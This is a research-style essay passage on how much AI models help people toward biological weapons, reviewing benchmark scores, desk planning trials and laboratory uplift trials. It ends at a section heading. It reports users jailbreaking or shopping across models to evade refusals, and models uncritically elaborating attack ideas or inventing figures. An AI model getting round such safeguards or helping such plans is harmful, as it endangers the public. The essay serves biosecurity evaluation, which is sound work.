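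Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. When SecureBio published its results, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

Scores have since passed 50%. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it outscored every expert who had taken the test. Later scores appear in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the September card for Mythos 5.1 and the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

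| Who took the test | Results published | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialisms | 2025 | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 2025 | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| OpenAI o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 56% | Anthropic |
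| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |
| Beam | November 2026 | 52% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

Small gaps in this table mean little. Anthropic changed how it ran the test during 2026. With the old method, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, but with the new one Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. Some evaluators also leave out the questions with images. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used only the 101 text questions, so its scores are not comparable with scores on the full set. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, so some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the key.

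Beam's troubleshooting score of 52% is probably the most important recent result, though not the highest. It is far above the expert average, and because Beam is open-weight, nobody can withdraw the help it gives.

The VCT is good evidence against the strongest version of the sceptics' claim, because non-experts with a search engine failed to answer its questions. But SecureBio kept only questions that non-experts failed, so the test doesn't show how often a novice would run into one. Even if a novice could solve nine problems out of ten with an ordinary search, the tenth could still end the project.

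A high score shows that the model can give correct answers, but not that those answers would be useful to a particular person. The virologists who wrote the test had already turned each problem into a clear question with the relevant details, and a beginner may not know which details are relevant. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring beginners to the point where they need expert advice.

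Even the best models give a wrong or incomplete answer about four times in ten. Someone who needed five correct answers in a row, with a 58% chance of each, would get all five only about 7% of the time. Real users can try again when an experiment fails, so their chances are better than this, but each failure uses up time and materials.

People may also not use the help they have. Almost all the virologists SecureBio asked after the test in 2025 expected large productivity gains from a model that matched their performance, yet none of them was using LLMs at work. The answer would probably be different now. The VCT also does not measure danger, since it covers standard techniques and leaves out material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

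### Information that nobody has published

In late 2024, Kevin Esvelt and other scientists were about to release a long technical report on a biological danger that very few people had recognised. Until then, Esvelt had an unusual chance to test a model on a question whose answer he knew but the model could not have learned from its training data.

*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* describes a test of 12 people with graduate training in biology. They had an hour to predict what would happen in a scenario from a report they did not know about. Ten had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two had only web search. Their predictions were graded against the report on a 100-point scale. The group with the model averaged 28.5, and the group without it averaged 43.5. An old magazine article on a related subject, graded the same way, scored 36.

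The difference was not statistically significant, and could hardly have been with only two people in the comparison group. A model might still make people do worse. Claude gave participants a plausible but wrong reason to dismiss the danger, and they tended to accept it.

Esvelt then questioned the same model himself, trying not to give anything away, and its summary scored 80.2. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored about 5 even when he questioned it. He suggests that models pass through stages. At first they cannot reason about a threat, and then they can do so only with a person who already knows about it. Later models might reveal it to an expert who doesn't know about it, and eventually to someone with no training.

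By this account, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could explain the danger only to someone who already understood it. This would not help an attacker, but a developer might take it as a warning that the next model could need less guidance. Esvelt proposes that scientists who have kept their concerns about other threats private test new models under secure conditions, so that developers have time to add safeguards.

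The study is too small and too old to support many conclusions about current models. Esvelt also could not be sure how much his questions gave away, since persisting with the right topics is a kind of hint. Another weakness is that copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the grading. The study is still interesting because the same model produced such different results for different users, which a test without users would have missed.

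Red-teaming of much stronger models in 2026 produced similar results. Biology experts who worked with Claude Mythos 5 praised its command of the literature and its ability to combine knowledge from different fields. According to Anthropic, several credited it with design help that "few people could provide on demand". But the help stayed within published knowledge. The chemistry experts found it hard to get anything beyond the published literature on threats without special prompting. In a separate exercise, five teams worked on scenarios with the model, and all chose the same broad type of agent.

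The results for Mythos 5.1 were similar. Anthropic reports that red-teamers found it very reliable for reviewing literature, but both specialists and generalists said it did not give them ideas they lacked. It tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. The biology experts gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert in these exercises has yet given any model a 4.

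Other tests show that models can produce correct answers that nobody has published. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave Mythos 5.1 unpublished measurements of RNA sequences and asked it to predict the results for further sequences. The model beat at least nine in ten of the 57 human specialists who had attempted the task. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 a research aim and a set of samples, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched a study scientists had carried out but not published. Models also do well on questions about matters that only a handful of specialists know. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on its World-Class Bio test, which has 96 open-ended questions of this kind.

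These findings are compatible with those of the red-teamers. In the RNA task and the research exercise, someone had already set the goal. The red-teamers found the model lacking in unexpected approaches to problems that nobody had defined for it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announces that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Open problems also come with a goal, but models that can solve them may not stay weak at biological ideas for long.

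The red-teamers' judgement that a model lacks new ideas is also less certain than a test score. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 depends mostly on human red-teaming. Small panels judged the ideas by reading them, and nobody tried them in a laboratory. Experts can misjudge a surprising idea. All 43 scientists behind the warning that Esvelt used at first doubted that the danger was real. A red-teamer could likewise dismiss a correct idea as speculation, and Anthropic would then count that judgement as evidence that the model lacks new ideas.

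### What public information costs

Most of the material a model retrieves and gathers is on the internet, but a person without the model still has to know what to search for, spend time finding it, and work out which sources to believe. Reducing that work counts as uplift for Gupta and colleagues, whose account covers any reduction in the time, skill, judgement or tacit knowledge that a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that the web is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help a reader who gets stuck.

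The UK AI Security Institute thinks AI might shorten the design of a plasmid, a ring of DNA often used in genetic engineering, from weeks to days. However, the models it tested still could not reliably complete the whole design.

Anthropic reports a larger estimate from a defensive exercise in which pairs of one biologist and one LLM expert had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease, using Mythos 5. Expert graders thought the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. At eight hours a day, the average is 580 hours, or 36 times as long. If the graders were counting one person's work, the ratio is 18, because each team had two members. No team attempted the task without the model, so both ratios depend on the graders' guesses. In a later Anthropic exercise with Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants thought the task would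 have been impossible without the model, but this is also an impression that was not tested against a group working without it.

Models reduce the time users spend searching but can increase the time they spend checking. Red-teamers found that Mythos 5 presented figures with the same confidence whether it had taken them from a source, estimated them or made them up, and that they could tell which only by recalculating. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 almost never invents a citation, but it sometimes misstates what a real paper found, and noticing this takes knowledge of the field. GPT-5.5 misread a paper during SecureBio's testing and defended its mistake until an expert corrected it. Web pages are often wrong too, but a reader can check who wrote them and compare them with others. Wrong advice also seems to have held back some of the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial.

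A simple formula shows how much checking matters. Let s be the hours needed to produce an answer, c the hours needed to check it, and q the chance that it is right. If the user can recognise a wrong answer after checking it, and then starts again, the average time to a right answer is

(s + c) / q

Suppose that with a search engine someone needs 20 hours to produce an answer and 4 to check it, and is right 80% of the time. If they start again whenever the answer is wrong, they need an average of 30 hours to get a correct one. With a model, the same person needs 1 hour to produce an answer and 8 to check it, and is right 60% of the time, for an average of 15 hours. Producing an answer is twenty times as fast with the model, but the total time is only halved. If a less knowledgeable user needs 17 hours to check the model's answer, the average is again 30 hours and the model saves no time. A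 user who doesn't check has an answer within an hour, but it is wrong 40% of the time.

All these numbers are invented, but an uplift trial could measure the real ones. It could give one group the internet, a second group the internet and a model, and a third group the internet and a folder of relevant public documents chosen by an expert. If the people with the folder did as well as those with the model, the model's main contribution would be finding the material. If the people with the model did better, the model would probably be helping them understand or apply the material.

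The organisers could also plant known mistakes in the folder and in some of the model's answers, then record how many people caught them and how long it took. They could let everyone work until they succeeded or gave up. With a one-hour deadline, as in the MIT class, information that takes three hours to find looks the same as information that is impossible to find.

Evaluators could usefully record when people give up searching, because saving the same amount of time matters more to some attackers than to others. A group willing to search for years would eventually find public material, so a model mainly saves it time. Someone who would give up after a weekend might never get the information without a model, even though it is all online.

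## Do users with a model produce better plans and answers at a desk?

After finding the right information, a person still has to turn it into a correct plan or answer. Researchers can study this step without a laboratory by giving people a written task, letting some of them use a model, and asking experts to grade the results. The first two such trials came out in January 2024, and neither found a significant benefit from the models, but trials since 2025 have found large benefits.

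### The two trials of January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND that used models from the summer of 2023. Researchers in teams of three played attackers such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. The organisers aimed to give each team a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew LLMs. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two models, called LLM A and LLM B in the study. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for a biological attack.

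Four specialists in biology and four in security graded the plans for feasibility on a 9-point scale. They scored the plans separately, met to hear the reasons for the highest and lowest scores, and then scored them again. Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of feasibility into one score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

Viability is the geometric mean of the operations and biology scores. Because an attack needs both parts to work, this mean is used to give unequal scores a lower result than an ordinary average would. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37 instead of 2.88.

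The four internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the eight teams with a model averaged 3.30. The difference of −0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about two times in three. The published team scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the study can't rule out that the models raised scores by up to about 0.8 points. Scores depended more on the team than on access to a model. Both the lowest score among these 12 teams, 1.98, and the highest, 5.11, came from teams with a model. No plan came close to 7, the lowest score that the graders called satisfactory.

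OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with more people and much less time. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone had the internet, and half of each cohort also had GPT-4. They worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours on five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn a complete process. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

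GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points. It saved neither group any time. Completeness may have risen partly because a model writes down everything it has, while a person searching the web may find a detail and not record it.

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it had run. Making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures on five tasks in two cohorts would make 50 comparisons and lower the threshold to 0.1%. OpenAI notes that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

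A strict correction guards against false alarms, but OpenAI designed the trial as a tripwire and acknowledges that, for a tripwire, missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm. Many people nonetheless took the two studies as evidence that chatbots added nothing. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies were too limited to treat as conclusive.

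### What refusals do to the result

The models in the RAND study still had their safeguards. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and one team said it was "hard to even use as a research assistant". Its users went back to searching the web, and to that extent the study compared teams that were all relying on the internet.

A simple formula shows how refusals can hide uplift. Let u be the gain if the model answered every request, c the loss from wasted time if it refused every one, and r the share of requests that it refuses. The measured gain is then roughly

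(1 − r) × u − r × c

Suppose a model's full cooperation would raise a plan's score by 1 point, full refusal would lower it by 0.4 points, and the model refuses 60% of requests. The average gain would be 0.16 points, which is almost certainly too small to detect in a study of 12 teams. But someone who removed the refusals would gain the full point.

Refusals probably don't explain the whole result, however. LLM B was more willing to discuss the subject, yet its teams scored 0.56 points below the internet-only teams, also not a significant difference. Some of its users said that checking its answers cancelled out the time it saved. Mouton and colleagues also added a team skilled at jailbreaking. It got the highest score, though its plan didn't go through the second round of grading, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The chat logs showed that this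 team earned its biology score mostly by reading academic papers carefully. The models of 2023 may have offered little help, even to people who could get past the refusals.

OpenAI gave its biologists a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. A keyword search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists', though these counts include a few technical errors. When OpenAI had GPT-4 look for the same problems, it found a smaller gap, with 28 affected responses among the students and 17 among the biologists. The trial therefore can't show whether the biologists' larger gain in accuracy came from their training, the missing safeguards or both.

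### Anthropic's trials without safeguards

By 2025, Anthropic was testing its models with the safeguards off. In its trial of Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has compared AI developers' safety practices, reports that each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through outside firms. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

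*Claude 4*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that the internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each ±13 points. The ratio between them was 2.53, compared with 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic adds that the plans written with Claude had substantially fewer critical failures.

Anthropic had set a threshold of 2.8 for this trial. It judged the ratio of 2.53 close enough that it could not rule out a serious risk, and released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether the company's tests supported this decision. The ratio alone was a fragile basis for it. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.9, over the threshold, even if the group using Claude had done no better. One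 or two unusually good or bad plans could move the average of such a small group by 3 points. Anthropic was therefore right not to treat a ratio slightly below the threshold as ruling out a serious risk.

A higher score also did not mean the plans would work. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that both Claude 4 models made critical errors that "would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

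The next important trial, reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, measured such errors directly. Anthropic made this model available only to selected partners in April 2026. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that is already in the scientific literature. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical points, and an error on any one of these would make the whole procedure fail.

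| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Six more biologists had only the internet, and Anthropic reports that the group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than they did. The earlier trial also had an internet-only group. Average rubric scores ranged from 27% for one of the two internet-only groups to 68% for the model working alone, according to *Section 2*, another set of notes on the card.

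Biologists who used Claude Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those who used the older Opus 4.5. However, the Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four, and with ten people in each group, a difference of one error could also be due to chance. The smaller gaps in the table are therefore poor evidence that newer models are better or worse.

### Why a better plan may still fail

Nobody in the virology trial wrote a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. Any critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, so a protocol with four would fail just as one with seven would. Anthropic had decided in advance to consider the result notable if the group with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, but the group's average was well above that.

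Fewer errors do bring a working protocol nearer, but the relationship is far from linear. Assume that the 18 critical points are equally difficult and that errors on them are independent. Someone who makes m critical errors on average then gets all 18 points right with probability

(1 − m/18)^18

If errors were independent, an average of 6.6 errors would give about a 0.03% chance of a protocol without critical failures. The chance would be 0.7% with 4.3 errors and 15% with 1.8. Real errors are not independent, because someone who misunderstands one step will probably get related steps wrong too. But the calculation shows why "nobody produced a working plan" can stay true through several generations of models and then quite suddenly stop being true. The average number of errors is therefore an earlier warning sign than the number of complete protocols.

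Anthropic emphasises that this procedure is difficult even for experts, so someone with a perfect protocol would still be far from carrying it out.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists with similar training to spend up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview planning a catastrophic scenario. Outside experts found technical gaps in even the best plans and judged the results similar to those from earlier models. In several cases the model had elaborated a user's unworkable idea without challenging it, which is the kind of help that makes a plan longer and more convincing to its author without making it more likely to succeed.

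### Novices on eight sets of tasks

The trials so far asked people to write plans or protocols. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, from February 2026, the 57 novices mostly answered difficult questions with known answers. The ten without technical backgrounds alternated between tasks with and without models, so each served as their own comparison. The 47 who could program typically did one long task, with or without models. Participants given models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for later participants, Claude Opus 4. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

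The headline result is that novices with models were "4.16 times more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This number is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the success rates. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%. At 5% the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and at 17% they are 0.17/0.83, or 0.205. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 3.9, and the published 4.16 comes from a statistical model fitted to the unrounded data. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4, and the difference is 12 percentage points. This is a large effect, but most answers were wrong even with the AI models.

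The gains varied widely between tasks. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. On a similar test about practical work with human pathogens, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. On one coding task the scores were 16.7% and 77.8%, while on another everyone in both groups scored zero. On three of the four task sets with an expert baseline, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the multiple-choice tests.

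More time would probably not have helped the novices without models catch up. Participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes. On most task sets, scores kept improving for those with models but stayed much the same for those without, who had apparently got as far as they could with a search engine.

In one of the eight task sets, a long virology exercise, the models made no significant difference. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The organisers attribute this to having given everyone the key scientific paper at the start, which turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If so, much of the models' help to novices elsewhere may have been in finding the right material, which a good librarian could also have done. But this was a single exercise with about 15 people, and the organisers had accidentally left a required part out of the instructions, so the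 explanation needs a proper test.

The participants with models used ordinary ones with safeguards, yet 89.6% of them gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. The organisers had an LLM mark any written comments that described a struggle with refusals, but they did not ask participants about this directly, so the figure includes people who did not bring the subject up. The marking may also have been unreliable, since the LLM applied another label, "LLM refusal", to 25% of participants with models and to 22% of those without, who had no model to refuse them.

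The finding is still plausible, because people with several models can take a refused question to another one. When the organisers ran four models alone on the long virology exercise, two refused most or all of the requests, and the others evidently did not. Someone with access to all four faces, in effect, only the safeguards of the most permissive one. These results reflect the safeguards of mid-2025. The tasks were also test questions, which may be less likely to trigger safeguards than an attacker's own requests.

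Models also made the novices more confident, but confidence was a poor guide to how well they scored. Among people who said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with models averaged about 45% and those without averaged about 35%. An attacker with similarly misplaced confidence would go ahead with many bad plans.

### A graded text is not a completed act

The main objection to all these trials is that nobody put the plans and answers into practice. Mouton and colleagues say that carrying out an attack would probably be harder than planning it. OpenAI found dangerous information easier to find online than it had expected. Because biological attacks have still been rare, it concluded that the bottleneck was more likely to be laboratory access or expertise. Anthropic calls its own text-based trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's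 persistence.

Anthropic replies that planning and know-how are among the bottlenecks, and that they account for a growing share of the difficulty as materials become easier to get. Synthetic DNA has become cheaper, suppliers sell standardised kits, and basic laboratory equipment is easy to buy. In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) take a more worried view than RAND's 2024 study did, and call for benchmarks that test whether a model can guide a user through the key elements of success.

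The failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks gives the reply some support, since Mouton and colleagues attribute it to a poor understanding of the bacterium involved. But if the cult failed because it lacked hands-on experience, a better document would not have prevented the failure.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Let a be the chance that a plan is workable and e the chance that the person can carry out a workable plan. The chance of success is roughly

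a × e

Doubling a doubles the chance of success, whatever e is, so planning matters. But if e is one in a thousand, raising a from 10% to 20% adds only one success in 10,000 attempts. Desk trials provide evidence about a but almost none about e, which a model might also change. So far, laboratory trials have found much smaller gains than the recent desk trials.

A desk trial can therefore give better grounds for reassurance than for alarm. If capable people with a strong model, no refusals and enough time still write protocols that cannot work, an attacker who followed such a protocol as written would fail. The Mythos Preview trial offers this reassurance for one procedure and one model. It is less reassuring about an attacker who would learn from the first failure and return to the model for help.

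### Why the results differ

Between the early and later trials, the models became stronger, some organisers removed the safeguards, and the grading changed. Any of these could explain why the gains grew.

| Trial | Models | Safeguards | What graders scored | Change with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two from 2023 | On | Whether a whole attack plan was viable | −0.22 on a 9-point scale, not significant |
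| OpenAI, students | GPT-4 | On | Accuracy on five separate tasks | +0.25 on a 10-point scale, not significant |
| OpenAI, biologists | GPT-4 | Off | The same | +0.88 on a 10-point scale, not significant |
| Anthropic, acquisition plans | Claude Opus 4 | Off | Points on a rubric | From 25% to 63% |
| Anthropic, virology protocols | Claude Mythos Preview | Off | Points on a rubric and critical failures | Significantly better than internet only |
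| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Several from 2025 | On | Mostly answers to set questions | From about 5% to over 17% |

Differences in safeguards are the weakest of the three explanations. The biologists in OpenAI's 2024 trial gained less than a point even though their model almost never refused, while the novices of 2025 gained a great deal from ordinary models with safeguards. Whether a model had safeguards could still have affected the size of the gain in any of these trials.

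Anthropic's acquisition trial and the RAND study probably got different results mainly because the trial used stronger models, which is also Anthropic's explanation. Comparing the two studies is weak evidence for this by itself, because they also differed in time allowed, team size, grading and safeguards. Better evidence comes from within the acquisition trial, where the ratio on the same task was 1.70 with Sonnet 4 and 2.53 with Opus 4.

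The grading method also affects the measured gains. The RAND graders judged whether an entire plan would work, so one bad section could make the whole plan fail. A rubric gives credit for each correct element, so a long text written with a model can score more points. This may have inflated the gains in Anthropic's trials. It cannot explain why novices' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose more than fivefold, because fluent writing does not earn points on a multiple-choice test.

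The change in grading also makes the early and recent results look more contradictory than they are. In 2024, the RAND graders judged whether plans would work and found that they would not, with or without a model. In 2026, the biologists with Mythos Preview got more of the protocol right, but by the same standard their plans still would not have worked.

The clearest way to separate the explanations would be to repeat the RAND exercise with an old model and a new one, each with and without safeguards, and have the same graders score every plan. This would be expensive because scores in the original study varied so much between teams that detecting a gain of half a point would take about 50 teams with a model and 50 without, or 300 people in all. Testing individuals on narrower tasks, as most researchers have done since, is cheaper but gives weaker evidence about whether anyone can put together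 a whole plan that works.

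## Do novices with a model succeed more often in a laboratory?

A better plan is useful only to someone who can carry it out. In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran the largest public test of whether models help novices carry out laboratory work. Among its 153 novices, those with models did not complete the main series of tasks more often than those with the internet alone. Most experts who made forecasts had expected a clear benefit, and people still disagree about why the test didn't show one.

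### Eight weeks at the bench

The trial used five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so nobody could finish with anything dangerous. Participants had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive over several generations, join pieces of DNA into plasmids (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself, and measure the RNA in a sample. The cell, cloning and virus tasks made up the core sequence, and the main outcome was how many people completed all three.

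Most participants were undergraduates. Half had a background in biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, so they had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked but could not ask anyone for help or study at home.

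Everyone took a four-hour course on using LLMs before the organisers randomly assigned them to groups. The 77 people in one group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups, so the scientists who assessed them did not know which came from people with models.

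The table compares the success rates with those the organisers had assumed when they planned the trial.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Assumed with models | Assumed with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | – | – |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 85.5% | 58.5% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 63% | 42% |
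| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | – | – |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 18.8% |

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The organisers used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from the models, and got a P-value of 0.759. If the models had no effect, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four.

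The best evidence of a benefit came from cell culture, where the success rates were 68.8% with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). However, the organisers tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. Both P-values are one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double them. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

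### What nine successes can show

There were only nine successes in total, so a little luck could have changed the main result. If two more people with models had succeeded and two fewer without, the counts would have been 6 and 3, and the result would have been that models double a novice's chances. The actual ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to models multiplying them by more than two and a half.

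The number of people needed in each group to detect a given change is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

where p0 and p1 are the success rates without and with a model. The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives about 320 people per group, or 640 in all, which is more than four times as many as Active Site had. A one-sided test like Active Site's would need about 250 per group.

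If the organisers' assumptions had been right, 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the effect. They were nearly right about how many people would manage cell culture with the internet alone, but far too optimistic about cloning and virus production. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes in the internet-only group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

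Before the trial's results came in, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) forecast that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed it, which is consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 13%, so the forecast for that group was much too high. But the forecasters also expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval for that ratio. We can conclude that novices with mid-2025 models rarely completed the sequence in eight weeks, but not that the models made no difference to their small chance of doing so.

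### Signs of help along the way

The organisers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that LLMs make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that interval, and about an 86% probability that the LLMs helped at all.

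This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, because the organisers added the analysis only after low completion rates had left the planned tests with little statistical power. The same method gives an estimated gain of 1.32 times for the core sequence, even though fewer people with LLMs than without completed it. The estimate draws on results from tasks where LLM users did better, which is reasonable only if an LLM's help with one task predicts its help with another.

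The organisers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had more completions at every step except the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four, so a group in which more people got started would tend to lead at the later steps too. The organisers estimated an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

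Cloning kept the models' users from doing better on the core sequence. The percentages imply that 14 people with models produced the virus, compared with 9 without. Only 4 of the 14 completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 9. Participants had to succeed with cells before attempting the virus, so those who produced the virus but didn't complete all three tasks must have failed at cloning.

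A possible reason, based on the conversations with the models, is that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models first requested cloning materials sooner than those without, but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

Most people made substantial use of the models, with an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them grew more confident that a model would have helped.

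### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, an earlier pilot, raises the question of whether laboratory trials should aim for statistical significance. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, none with laboratory experience, tried to get harmless bacteria to take up a gene and produce a protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

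On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt the totals were four and three, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein in samples from three ChatGPT users and two people in the internet-only group. Even if ChatGPT had no effect, its users would lead by at least one person half the time by chance. With groups this small, only a result as lopsided as 4 to 0 or 5 to 1 would be statistically significant. The organisers also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made it easier for the internet-only group to catch up.

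They concluded that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They recommend "description over power", which means recording what people do at each stage, including the number and kind of mistakes they make. This is how they found that, in an early version of the study, a ChatGPT with voice and video kept directing volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The text-only o1 seemed to solve this problem, but reading its long answers slowed people down.

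The pilot's organisers also recommend dividing a procedure into segments, and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. This would have helped in Active Site's trial, where people who failed with cells never got to try producing the virus. The organisers' rule for the size of a study is less convincing, because it is based on how persistent an attacker is rather than how often a model helps. They suggest that the group with a model should be about as large as one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure, so a 1% chance would call for 100 people. But even if the model turned failure into success for 1% of people, a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of including none of them.

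Descriptions of individual cases also can't show the size of an effect. Ten detailed case histories may explain how a model misleads people, but they can't distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 10%. Descriptions may be most useful for explaining a result that someone has already measured by counting outcomes, which is how researchers used Active Site's records in November 2026.

### Hands or advice

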